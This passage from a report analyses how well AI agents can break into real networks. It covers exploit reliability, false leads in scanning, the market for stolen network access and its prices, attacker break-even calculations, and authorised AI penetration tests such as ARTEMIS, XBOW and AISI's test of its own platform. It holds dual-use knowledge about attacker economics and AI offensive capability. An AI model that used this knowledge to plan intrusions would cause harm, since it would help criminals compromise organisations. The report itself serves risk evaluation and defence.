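| Rank | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Never crashes the service, which excludes nearly all attacks on a program's memory |
| Great | Has a default target, and detects the right target automatically or checks the version first |
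| Good | Has a default target that is the usual case for this software |
| Normal | Reliable, but only for a specific version that it cannot dependably detect |
| Average | Generally unreliable, but works at least half the time on common systems |
| Low | Works less than half the time on common systems |
| Manual | Works 15% of the time or less and mostly just crashes the service, or needs special configuration by the user |

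A rank describes how an exploit performs against a suitable target that has the flaw. The chance of success against a server picked from a search engine also depends on whether the server has the flaw and whether anything blocks the attack. The difference between Good and Normal depends largely on how much the attacker knows, so a benchmark that names the exact version can make a Normal exploit as dependable as a higher-ranked one.

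Hacktron's own tests suggest that AI could change this part of the attack considerably. The most advanced models it tried adapted the PHP2Shell exploit to a new target in hours, while the open models failed. If the need to adapt exploits kept most attackers out, a model that can do so in hours removes much of their difficulty. However, adapting an exploit is easier with a copy that the attacker can take apart than with a server whose configuration is hidden, and evaluators should state which of the two they tested.

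### When a failed attempt explains nothing

An attacker whose exploit fails often can't tell why. The server may have a backported fix, or it may have the flaw but an unexpected configuration. A filter in front of the server may have removed part of the attack, or the firewall may have started dropping traffic from the attacker's address. In each case, the attacker may get no reply.

Izhikevich and colleagues used harmless scans to test whether hosts block a scanner after answering its first request. On less popular ports, 5% of services that answered the first request did not answer the second. When the researchers tried again from a new address, 70% of the silent hosts they tested replied, which showed that most of the hosts tested had been blocking the scanner and had not gone offline. An agent with only one address could easily conclude that such a host no longer exists.

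Metasploit allows for this uncertainty in its checks, which many exploits run before the attack itself. A check can report that the target is vulnerable, appears vulnerable, is running the kind of service the exploit targets, is safe, or is unknown. To confirm that a target is vulnerable, a check usually has to trigger the flaw in some way, which may harm the service. Public scanners avoid such checks, so their records contain mostly weaker evidence.

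Even a careful probe can cause damage. Censys once sent a protocol-compliant request that triggered a bug in some Juniper routers, and it had to stop scanning until Juniper had developed a fix and customers had had time to install it. An exploit that corrupts memory is much riskier. If it crashes Calder's gateway, the attacker loses the way in, at least for a while. Results from a range that restarts the service after every failure don't reflect this loss of access.

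Scanning by itself attracts much less attention. Durumeric and colleagues cite a measurement of 20 probes a minute at a typical honeypot. On a range where the agent's scan is the only traffic from outside, a defender would notice it far more easily than Calder's staff would.

### Eighteen true leads and forty-nine false ones

The errors described so far matter most when few of the systems an attacker examines are vulnerable. Suppose an agent examines 1,000 hosts, 20 of which have a particular flaw. Its check recognises 90% of the vulnerable hosts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they describe a fairly good check.

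| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not vulnerable | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The agent has 67 leads, of which only 27%, or about 18, are real. If its exploit works on half the vulnerable hosts, it gains nine footholds from 67 attempts, a success rate of 13%. If each attempt takes three hours because the exploit needs adapting, the agent spends 201 hours in total, or about 22 per foothold.

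If the same agent is tested on a benchmark whose only host is vulnerable, the exploit still works half the time, so the agent scores 50% and needs an average of six hours per foothold. The agent is no more skilled than before, but the benchmark leaves out the false leads, which accounted for almost three quarters of the work.

False leads are another reason to give up early on a host. When the exploit fails on one of the 67 flagged hosts, the chance that the host is vulnerable drops from 27% to about 16%, so the agent should probably try another.

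A single-host benchmark can't measure false alarms, because it has no sound host to flag. In this example, false alarms matter more than missed flaws. If the check caught all 20 vulnerable hosts but still flagged 5% of the others, 29% of the leads would be real. If it still missed two but flagged only 1% of the sound hosts, the share would rise to about 65%. AgentCyberRange, where agents lost many steps on decoys, is closer to the real problem, but more than a quarter of its machines lie on a route to the goal, compared with one in fifty here.

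The example fits a rare flaw better than a widespread one like PHP2Shell. In the first week after the fix, three quarters of the PHP services that revealed a version reported a vulnerable one. If 750 of the 1,000 hosts were vulnerable, the same check would give 675 true leads and about 12 false ones. Finding a vulnerable server would then be easy, and nearly all the difficulty would be in making the exploit work. A faithful set of tests would need both rare and widespread flaws, since an agent could handle one kind well and the other poorly.

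### From an exposed service to a way in

A search engine's record shows that something answered at an address, and often what it was, but not whether an attacker could have broken in. IPinfo's *The Internet Brief #1* makes this point about 620,000 addresses that reported a PHP version that its developers no longer patch. Some of those servers get patches from their Linux distributor, and others are behind protections that a scan doesn't detect.

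The same newsletter describes a cyberattack that forced refrigeration systems into defrost at hundreds of French supermarkets on the night of 11 October 2026. A scan five days earlier had found 2,528 control pages for Danfoss refrigeration equipment open to the internet, 1,331 of them in France. The attackers may have come in through those pages, but nobody has confirmed how they got in.

A scan from outside also can't show which internal systems a host connects to. If Calder's website is on shared hosting, an attacker who takes it over has a foothold at the hosting company and may find no connection to the design server. Many of the abandoned machines in Censys's records may be just as isolated. But the attackers who took over the 24 Palo Alto firewalls also reached an internal management server, so an exposed device does sometimes lead to internal systems. The number of exposed systems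 therefore doesn't give the access rate or the takeover rate.

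## How real attackers get in, and the market in stolen access

Incident investigators know how some attackers actually got in, which counts of exposed systems can't show. In two large collections of their cases, software flaws were the most common way in, accounting for just under a third of intrusions. Many of the others began with a deceived employee or a stolen password, which AI tests rarely include. Some began with a foothold that another criminal had already gained. Initial access brokers sell such footholds, and their trade is the best argument for starting an AI agent inside the network.

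### How recorded intrusions began

Mandiant, Google's security firm, investigates break-ins for clients. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of that work in 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools data on over 22,000 breaches in the year to October 2025 from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers.

| How the intrusion began | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, ransomware cases | Verizon |
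|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| Deceiving somebody in a live conversation, often by phone | 11% | – | 6% |
| Phishing by email or other message | 6% | – | 16% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 10% | 13% |
| Using a foothold gained by another group | 10% | 30% | – |
| Malicious or compromised website | 8% | 10% | – |
| Guessing passwords | – | 20% | – |

A dash means the company gives no separate figure. The rows match only roughly because the two companies define the routes differently. Mandiant's percentages cover cases where it could identify the route, and Verizon's leave out breaches that began with a mistake or an insider's misuse of access.

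Neither collection is a random sample of attacks. Clients call Mandiant when they need outside help, so it sees few of the attempts that a company's own staff stop at the first machine, and it misses those that nobody notices. Verizon depends less on one firm's clients, but it counts only breaches, meaning incidents in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data.

A few large campaigns may also account for much of both exploit figures. Verizon collected data in bulk on major extortion and espionage campaigns, so one flaw that criminals use against hundreds of companies can add hundreds of breaches to its count. In Mandiant's cases, attackers most often exploited flaws in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, all business software that companies expose to the internet. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before a patch existed, and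 Google's analysts tracked six more afterwards. An AI agent that fails against most products but finds one flaw of this kind could therefore get into more companies than an agent with a higher average score.

The share of breaches attributed to stolen credentials depends heavily on how investigators count. Verizon's figure fell from 22% to 13% in a year, partly because the company began counting pretexting separately. Pretexting is deception through an invented story, usually in a live exchange, and it often ends with the attacker using somebody's password. Under the old categories, the figure would have been 16%. It rises to 39% if Verizon includes every breach in which the attacker abused credentials at any point.

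Other collections of cases rank the routes differently. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team found that 65% of intrusions across more than 750 cases began with phishing, stolen credentials, password guessing or insiders, according to Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026). Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack. They blamed malicious email or phishing for half of the incidents, and for the first time in four years exploits were not the most common cause. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) also found phishing to be the most common route in its cases. Survey answers are weaker evidence than forensic work, but the sources disagree too much for a risk model to rely on any single figure for the share of attacks that begin with exploits.

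None of these shares is an access rate either. Suppose criminals send phishing messages to 10,000 companies and get into 100, then try an exploit on 500 others and also get into 100. Each route accounts for half the intrusions, but phishing worked on 1% of its targets and the exploit on 20%. Investigators see only the 200 victims, not the 10,300 companies that kept the attackers out.

### Deceived employees and leaked passwords

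In Mandiant's overall figures, phishing and stolen credentials account for 26% of intrusions and malicious websites for another 8%, a combined share slightly larger than that of exploits. Almost all the AI tests described so far measure attacks on software instead. Some include weak passwords that an agent can guess, but a leaked password is a different problem because the attacker has to find it, connect it to the right company and hope it still works.

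Deception can also make the rest of the attack unlike anything on a range. One group that Mandiant tracks phoned help desks, posed as employees and asked for password resets. Another persuaded staff to approve an attacker-controlled version of a legitimate business application, which gave it access to the company's data. If Calder kept its customer records in such an application, the attacker could copy them without controlling any of Calder's machines. Among the cloud intrusions that Mandiant investigated, 23% began with voice phishing and 6% with an exploit, but Zero Energy had no cloud login service.

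Many leaked passwords come from infostealers, a type of malware that copies saved logins from an infected computer. SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) reports Verizon's finding that 73% of ransomware victims had a credential leak or an infostealer infection in the year before the attack. For half of those victims, the leak or infection came within 95 days of the attack. SpyCloud treats this as proof of a pipeline from infostealers to ransomware.

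The figures are weaker evidence than that. The median small organisation in the same data had seven credential leaks a year, and the median larger one had 20. Seven leaks spaced evenly over a year would be 52 days apart, so a small organisation would usually have a recent leak on any date, whether or not an attacker used it. For stronger evidence, Verizon would need to compare the victims with similar companies that were not attacked.

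Even in a single case, investigators often can't tell how an attacker obtained a password. Sophos (2026) explains in its report on active adversaries that many victims have too few logs to show this, and that a broker or an infostealer may have taken the password long before the intrusion. Some intrusions in the "stolen credentials" row of the table may therefore have begun with phishing or a purchase.

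### How a foothold changes hands

In the simplest form of the trade, a broker and a buyer meet on a criminal forum:

1. The broker gets into many organisations, usually without choosing them. Mandiant describes malicious advertisements, fake software downloads and compromised websites that infect whoever visits. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the Conti ransomware group, adds spearphishing, stolen logins for remote desktops, and software flaws.
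2. The broker secures the foothold, for example by installing a way back in or collecting passwords, and may look around the network.
3. The broker advertises it. A listing typically gives the victim's country, industry and revenue, and the type of access for sale.
4. The buyer pays and receives an address with a login, control of a backdoor or some other means of entry. The buyer then raises privileges and moves through the network, as an agent does in an assumed-breach test.

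Mandiant also describes two closer arrangements. In one, the buyer advertises first, naming the countries or company sizes it wants, and offers the broker a share of the profits. In the other, two groups regularly work together on terms that outsiders rarely learn. Security companies that count forum listings miss most of this business. They also count offers instead of sales, and a broker may advertise the same victim more than once.

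This division of labour appeared in 9% of the incidents that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. Another group's foothold was the most common way in for ransomware, at 30% of cases, compared with 10% across all incidents. The training organisation SANS quotes the 30% without saying that it applies only to ransomware. The 10% may be too low, because Mandiant can class a password from a criminal forum as a stolen credential instead.

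The median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. In many cases, the first group's malware automatically installs the second group's malware under an existing agreement, so the broker doesn't need to find a buyer. Sales through a forum take longer. The second group may also wait before doing anything. In one case, the broker's malware sat idle for about 70 minutes before installing the partner's software, and the partner began to explore the network some 45 minutes after that.

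Another of Mandiant's cases shows how much the value of a foothold depends on how the victim's staff respond. A user followed a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of a common administration program. An access broker gave the resulting foothold to a ransomware group, which stole a large amount of customer data and deployed ransomware across the network. While Mandiant was helping the company recover, someone there ran another tampered program, and the same broker gave much the same foothold to a different group. The second group moved between machines and created accounts, but staff were now on the alert and removed it within two hours.

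How long access lasts varies a great deal. Across Mandiant's cases, the median intrusion went undetected for 14 days. That probably overstates how long a typical foothold lasts, because companies that clean an infected laptop within the hour seldom call an outside investigator. The median for ransomware was nine days, but those attackers often reveal themselves by demanding money. In CISA's exercise, access to the water utility was gone after 20 minutes, so a broker would have had nothing left to sell.

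### What stolen access costs

The cheapest access on sale is to individual people's accounts. In *Malware Finances and Operations*, Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023) collected prices from two criminal shops that sold access to victims' online accounts. The median price was $5 at one and $7 at the other, and at both shops about nine in ten offers cost no more than $20 to $30. The account's owner may not work anywhere an attacker wants to enter, and even a work login may give access only to a mailbox. These prices are therefore a poor guide to the price of a working position inside a company, because a broker who sells one has already done more of the attacker's work.

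The share of profits that ransomware groups offer for access, typically 20% to 50% according to Mandiant, gives a better idea of what they will pay. Verizon puts the median ransom at $139,875 among the 31% of victims who pay. If the whole ransom were profit, the broker's share would be about $28,000 to $70,000 per paying victim, or about $8,700 to $21,700 when averaged over all ransomware victims. These are rough estimates, since attackers have other costs and a median ransom can be far from the mean. But they suggest that a foothold in a company worth extorting is worth thousands of dollars to the right buyer, even though a single stolen account sells for a tiny fraction of that.

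### Bought footholds and granted ones

Evaluators can justify starting an AI attacker inside the network by pointing out that real attackers buy access in this market. The argument is strongest when the test supplies what a buyer would receive. The table compares some typical kinds of access for sale with the six starting positions from the beginning of the report.

| What the buyer receives | Nearest starting position | What a test may get wrong |
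|---|---|---|
| A login for the staff's remote-access gateway | 5, a user account | The password may stop working, or the gateway may ask for a second proof of identity |
| Malware on an employee's computer | 6, a shell on a joined machine | Security software may already have raised an alert |
| A web shell, a hidden page that runs an outsider's commands on a web server | 6 only if the server belongs to the domain | The server may have no route to the rest of the network |
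| An administrator's login | More than position 6 gives | Much of the work of gaining greater rights is already done |
| A login for a cloud service | None | The data may be there, with no internal network to cross |

AISI's ranges start the agent at position 4, with a network connection and no login, which is unlike any of these goods. A buyer usually has some credential or control of some machine, so AISI's agent starts with fewer rights than a typical buyer. The Astra models took over Zero Energy without that help, and a login would presumably have made their task easier. But AISI's connection never fails, and no security team tries to cut it off. The starting privileges in the small network that Mamun and colleagues built are closer to those a buyer gets, though the administrative rights in one scenario match an expensive purchase rather than an ordinary employee's login.

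The footholds on sale probably come mostly from weak networks, and buyers then pick the companies with enough revenue. Mandiant says some buyers refuse whole industries, such as healthcare or government, because of the risk to themselves. A realistic range for this threat would therefore imitate a fairly profitable company that had already failed to stop one simple attack. Zero Energy is probably much harder than such a range.

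### Victims who are never for sale

The market in stolen access is much more useful to an extortionist who will take any company like Calder than to a rival who wants Calder's pump designs. The rival has to wait until somebody offers access to Calder. Suppose brokers gain a new foothold in a random 1% of such companies each month and sell all of them. The chance that access to Calder goes on sale at least once in a year is then 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%, while the extortionist can choose from a new batch of companies every month.

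Leaked passwords narrow this gap a little. If small organisations really do have about seven leaks a year, a patient rival might find a Calder employee's password even when no broker has access to Calder's network. Whether the password gets the rival in depends on Calder's other login checks and on how quickly people change their passwords.

A purchase can also fail. The buyer pays an anonymous criminal for access that is hard to check beforehand, and the seller may have invented it or lost it since writing the advert. Other criminals may have it too. Nurmi and colleagues started from stolen data that criminals were sharing on forums, and found access to the same victims for sale at one of the shops. If several intruders use the same password, a careless one may alert the company and end everyone's access.

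The better markets are harder to enter. For *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023), researchers joined 23 underground communities. One admitted them by invitation, another screened them for knowledge of penetration testing, and others charged a fee. The screening was not very strict, since the researchers could give generic answers about commercial opportunities when asked why they wanted to join. But a complete novice might not pass the questions on penetration testing without help.

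Prices also differ between open and restricted markets. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) reports a median price of $100 for exploits and similar tools on open forums, and $2,000 on a Russian market that admits only people active in related communities. These prices are for tools, not footholds, but the gap suggests that the goods a serious attacker wants cost more and require some standing among criminals to buy.

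A profit-sharing deal removes the need for cash but makes reputation more important, because the broker earns nothing unless the buyer can finish the attack. Newcomers may also need money at other stages. RansomHub, which supplied ransomware to other criminals until April 2025, asked them for a $5,000 deposit and let them keep 90% of each ransom. The novice AI companies worry about may therefore have a capable agent but be unable to buy it access to a network.

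### When an attacker should buy

An attacker who will accept any victim should buy a foothold when it costs less than breaking in. If each attempt to break in costs c dollars and succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the attacker needs 1/s attempts on average, so the break-even price is c/s. At $50 per attempt and a 2% success rate, the attacker needs 50 attempts on average, and the break-even price is $2,500.

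The table shows how cheaper or better agents would change the decision. The first row repeats this example, and the other rows vary the two inputs.

| Cost per attempt | Success rate | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2% | $2,500 |
| $50 | 10% | $500 |
| $10 | 2% | $500 |
| $10 | 10% | $100 |
| $2.50 | 0.5% | $500 |

Cutting the cost of an attempt to a fifth lowers the break-even price as much as making attempts five times as successful, and doing both lowers it by a factor of 25. The last row uses roughly what one attempt with DeepSeek's model cost in Vals's test, according to Mediafax. At that price, an agent that succeeds once in 200 attempts costs as much per success as one that costs $50 per attempt and succeeds once in ten. It would also make many more failed attempts, each of which can alert a defender or use up a target.

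The agent in the previous section's example needed about 22 hours of work per foothold. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, a foothold would cost about $240 in computing, not counting the cost of servers or of finding the 1,000 hosts. The example's success rates are invented, so this is not an estimate of what Astra could do, but it does show that computing costs alone would not keep an attacker from trying if the agent had even moderate skill.

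The simple rule treats all footholds as equally good. If only half of the footholds on sale work, the most a buyer should pay falls from $2,500 to $1,250. A better position justifies a higher price. In an earlier example, an attacker reached the goal 60% of the time from a workstation in the domain, but only 20% of the time from the web server that an agent could break into by itself. That makes one workstation worth three web servers, so the buyer could pay up to $3,750 for it even if half the purchases fail.

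By the same calculation, with a 60% chance of takeover and a 31% chance that the victim pays, a profit share of $28,000 to $70,000 costs the attacker about $5,200 to $13,000 per foothold on average. An agent that gained equally good footholds for $2,500 each would be cheaper. Some groups might still prefer the broker, because they owe the broker nothing if the attack fails but would have to pay for the agent beforehand.

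Brokers could use better agents too, so those agents would not necessarily put them out of business. Brokers' costs would also fall, and competition would probably push their prices down along with the break-even point. Ransomware groups might then keep buying footholds, and buy more of them. A test that starts inside the network would still cover what those groups do with each foothold, but it would not measure the increase in supply, which could raise the number of victims as much as any improvement in what the agent does after entry.

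If the agent is bad at breaking in, an opportunist with money and contacts can buy access at the going price instead, so that price caps the cost of a weak access rate, at least while the supply lasts. The rival who wants Calder has no such cap. Attempts on fifty different companies may be roughly independent, but repeated attempts on Calder are not, because if its perimeter has no weakness that the agent can exploit, they will all fail for the same reason. In that case, c/s no longer gives the cost of success. Unless a broker happens to be selling access to Calder, the rival depends on the agent getting in by itself.

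## Authorised tests of AI agents on live networks

An organisation can test whether an AI agent could break into it by letting one try. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on a university's computer science networks, mainly with the team's own agent, ARTEMIS. *The Road to Top 1*, by the security company XBOW, describes how its agent performed in bug bounty programmes, in which organisations reward outsiders for reporting flaws. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) reports a test on AISI's own research platform. The owners agreed to all of these tests, and nobody planted the flaws, but the agents started in very different places.

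| | ARTEMIS | XBOW | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave permission | The university | Each organisation that ran a programme | AISI itself |
| Where the agent started | Position 5, inside with a user account | Position 2, outside with an address, sometimes perhaps with a login | Close to position 6, inside with a shell |
| Who set the scope | The university | Each organisation, in published rules | AISI's staff |
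| What people did | Watched every session, ready to stop it | Chose the targets and reviewed every report | Built the tests and checked the findings |

### ARTEMIS on a university network

The university's networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Ten security professionals tested them for about ten hours each, for a flat fee of $2,000. The AI agents worked from the same kind of machine as the professionals. Lin and colleagues counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work.

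Everyone had an account with a student's rights and used the university's VPN, an encrypted connection that puts an outside computer on the internal network. Seven of the subnets were also open to the internet, so an attacker at position 2 could have reached some of the same weaknesses. But all the agents' traffic went through the VPN, and the published findings mask the addresses, so readers can't tell which flaws an outsider could have used. The study therefore doesn't provide an access rate.

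The agents received address ranges and an instruction to find and exploit whatever they could. They had to decide which of thousands of ordinary machines deserved attention, a choice that most cyber ranges don't test.

ARTEMIS is software that runs other companies' models. A supervising model gives tasks to several sub-agents at once, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS reports it. The table compares two versions of ARTEMIS with the professionals and other agents.

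| Tester | Reports | Valid reports | Place out of 15 | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 1 | – |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 7 | $18 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 11 | – |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 14 | – |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 15 | – |
| Average professional | 7.1 | 6.9 | – | About $60 |

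The rankings depend on a score that combines each flaw's severity with its technical difficulty and deducts points if the tester didn't exploit the flaw. If testers were ranked only by their number of valid reports, the better version of ARTEMIS would have come third instead of second.

In Lin and colleagues' summary, the second-place finish and the $18 hourly cost appear close together but belong to different versions of the agent. The version that came second cost almost as much per hour as a professional. Over ten hours of work, it cost about $66 per valid finding, compared with about $87 for a professional at $60 an hour. Neither figure includes the cost of the people who watched the agents.

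Both versions found management systems that accepted default logins, the kind of weakness that let intruders into Idaho National Laboratory. Every professional also found at least one flaw that gave administrator-level access, so this network was not especially hard to attack from inside.

Agents' results on simulated networks and puzzles were a poor guide to their results on the university's live network. Incalmo had obtained something of value in 37 of MHBench's 40 networks, but on the university's network it stalled in early reconnaissance and found nothing. On the capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench, GPT-5 solved 49% with ARTEMIS and 46% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. On the university's network, GPT-5 came 7th with ARTEMIS and last with CyAgent. Software that keeps a model organised for ten hours seems to matter much more on a large network than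 on a short puzzle. Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task, although ARTEMIS ran the same models without a refusal.

### What the agents overlooked

ARTEMIS missed several flaws that the professionals found. Lin and colleagues had the GPT-5 version look again for four of these flaws, with hints of five strengths and up to two hours per attempt. It found every flaw with at least one of the hints, and they concluded that its main difficulty was recognising weaknesses, not exploiting them. That fits AgentCyberRange, where naming the vulnerable pages doubled GPT-5.5's success rate. But when the hint named only the machine, ARTEMIS still missed at least three of the four flaws, often because it reported something minor and moved on. Getting an agent to the right machine may therefore achieve little if it doesn't know what to look for there. The evidence is thin because they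 tried each combination of flaw and hint only once.

The best professionals were more likely to use one weakness to get further into the network. The overall winner also did a lot of external reconnaissance before receiving a test machine, which Lin and colleagues say sped up the later work. One person's result can't establish how much that helped, but it suggests that the first stage had some value even in this test.

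ARTEMIS could follow up several leads at once, whereas one professional noted a promising directory server and never went back to it. The professionals also gave up on an old server when their browsers would not load its management page, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line. However, eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a graphical web page that ARTEMIS could not use properly. Models have since become better at operating graphical software, so this gap may have narrowed.

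Only 2 of the professionals' 71 reports were wrong or duplicates, compared with 7 of the 22 from ARTEMIS. In one case, ARTEMIS took a server's reply as proof that a default password had worked, when the server had actually sent ARTEMIS back to the login page. Both false reports from the better version of ARTEMIS claimed access to further systems, one to a database and the other to several departmental computers. An attacker who made these mistakes would waste time trying to use access they didn't have.

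No one knows how many flaws there were to find. Together, the professionals found 49 different ones, and most appeared in only one or two people's reports, so an eleventh professional would probably have found more. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) proposes a partial solution, in which experts keep adding confirmed findings to the list of known flaws, and agents are scored on how many of their reports are correct and how much of the list they find.

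The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But nobody can repeat the test exactly, because the university fixed the flaws before the study came out. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes this as a general drawback of testing on live systems, which lack the controlled conditions that make results comparable over time.

### XBOW and the bug bounty programmes

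XBOW's agent started closer to where a real outsider would, with no inside knowledge of the systems it tested and no access to their source code. The systems belonged to organisations with bug bounty programmes run by HackerOne. These organisations publish a list of the systems that researchers may attack and usually promise not to sue those who follow the rules.

HackerOne's programmes covered hundreds of thousands of possible targets, so XBOW had to choose among them. Its staff built separate software that read the programmes' rules and scored each site on features such as login forms, protective filters and the technology it used. The software also grouped near-identical sites, because a flaw in one was likely to recur in the others. Opportunistic attackers choose targets in a similar way, and none of the benchmarks or ranges described earlier includes this step. However, XBOW's engineers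 decided what made a target attractive, and the agent received an address. The process was also imperfect, and one programme removed XBOW under its ban on automatic scanners.

XBOW wrote that its agent needed no human input. But its founder, Oege de Moor, said in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that people choose the address and may supply a login before the agent works by itself, and that they check the findings at the end, as HackerOne requires.

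In June 2025, XBOW announced that it had reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking, and Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, reported that it had been first worldwide in the second quarter. It had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, with these outcomes at the time:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Acknowledged, mostly without a fix | 303 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |
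| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| "Informative" | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

XBOW also claimed that the programmes' owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but its own figures contradict this. Owners had accepted 433 of the 886 reports with an outcome, or 49%. The share rises to 72% if every duplicate described a real flaw that someone else had reported first. Some of the "informative" reports may also have been correct, because certain programmes excluded flaws in other companies' software, which an attacker could still exploit.

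HackerOne's data support the lower figure. Williams reports in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that autonomous agents made more than 1,100 submissions to the platform during the period covered, and that nearly half were valid. XBOW probably made many of these submissions, so the data are more useful for checking its account than as evidence about other agents.

HackerOne (2025) counted just over 560 valid reports from autonomous agents, 78% of them for cross-site scripting, which rarely gives an attacker a foothold. Some of XBOW's findings were more serious, including a previously unknown flaw in Palo Alto's GlobalProtect, the kind of remote-access product Calder's staff might use to work from home.

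*Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), by a former security researcher who is building a company in the same field, points out that the ranking measured reputation instead of earnings. XBOW had earned less than $40,000 in bounties since February 2024, and De Moor acknowledged that the agent cost more to run than it earned. This is weak evidence about whether such an agent would be profitable for a criminal, who could sell a foothold or demand a ransom, whereas a bug bounty programme often pays nothing.

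AI-assisted reports have become much more common since then. According to *MobileCybench* (2026), bounty platforms say that submissions have more than doubled since early 2026, and some programmes have paused payouts. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used data-transfer program, stopped paying bounties because AI-written reports overwhelmed them. But *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) adds that the reports have since improved so much that the maintainers spend hours a day on good ones. This suggests that AI has become better at finding flaws in code, but it doesn't show how often AI could break into a company's network.

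HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, says in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) that AI finds familiar kinds of flaws at scale but is less reliable when a flaw depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that customers can abuse. Her company sells access to human researchers, so she has an interest in this view. Even if she is right, AI agents may still gain initial access, because a default password or a known flaw in a gateway is a familiar kind of weakness and can be enough to get in.

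### AISI's attack on its own platform

AISI tested what an attacker could do after taking over one of its researchers' machines. For two weeks, its staff used several advanced models against a staging copy of its cloud research platform, which had the same defences as the real one but no real data or users. The attacker started with a researcher's shell on a developer's virtual machine and tried to gain higher privileges, read other researchers' data or steal credentials.

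The staff tried three methods. In the first, a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code. In the second, an agent working alone attacked the staging copy. In the third, a security researcher directed the model and approved each action.

Code review was the easiest method to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or not exploitable in practice. Senior engineers had to sort through them, so it ended up taking the most human time. Both other methods found a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route using less than £150 of tokens.

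Starting the agent inside the network suited this test of AISI's own defences. An agent that had to break in first might have failed and never found the five-step route. AISI could close that route without knowing whether an attacker would get in through phishing, a stolen password or a bribed employee. However, the £150 figure leaves out the work of obtaining a researcher's shell, so it isn't the full cost of breaking into AISI.

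The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a related government exercise that looked for flaws on both sides of the network perimeter. Staff from nine public bodies used AI to examine their published code for a month. They identified 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each, though existing protections covered some of them. One weakness would have let an outsider run code in the automated system behind an important digital service. This was code review, so it doesn't show that an agent could have carried out the attack, but attackers can read the same code.

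### What permission changes

Owners who authorise a test usually give the agent a list of what it may attack, which spares it much of the reconnaissance a real attacker would have to do. The university listed address ranges, which include any forgotten machines that a list of known applications would miss. But the ranges excluded cloud providers and outside suppliers. In a test of Calder on the same terms, the dealers' portal would be off limits if it were on shared hosting, even though a real attacker might begin there.

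The agents also had little reason to avoid detection. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. In AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alerting system raised no alerts, but a more advanced one flagged some of the agent's behaviour, including repeated attempts to use credentials. An attacker who set off the same alerts might have lost access before completing the five steps, as CISA's team did at the water utility.

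Permission also makes the agent's task harder in some ways. The university banned phishing, other deception and anything likely to lock accounts or interrupt services, so its testers could not use some of the most common ways into real companies. An agent might also avoid an exploit that could crash a server, while a criminal would take the risk.

The organisations that agree to such tests are probably unusual too. A company with a bug bounty programme has already invited many people to look for flaws and has presumably fixed the obvious ones. Calder may never have run such a programme, in which case it could be an easier target for XBOW's agent than most of the sites the agent attacked on HackerOne.

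XBOW came closest to measuring target selection, but it published the number of flaws found without the number of sites attacked. Its 433 accepted reports would imply far more flaws per site if the agent had tried 1,000 sites than if it had tried 50,000. To estimate an access rate, XBOW would have to count every site attacked, including those where the agent found nothing, and identify which flaws gave a foothold. A comparison with randomly chosen sites would show whether its scoring system had picked out the weaker ones.

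## AI agents and AI-assisted attackers on real networks without permission

An attacker without permission has no list of approved targets and no arrangement with the defenders. Since 2025, AI models have helped break into real organisations under these conditions, sometimes directed by criminals or spies and sometimes by accident during a test. How much we can learn from each case about unaided initial access depends on whether a person or the model chose the target, and which of them gained the first foothold.

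Two deliberate campaigns have detailed public accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes it is sponsored by the Chinese state. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a criminal, or perhaps a small group, used commercial AI services to help get into more than 600 firewalls.

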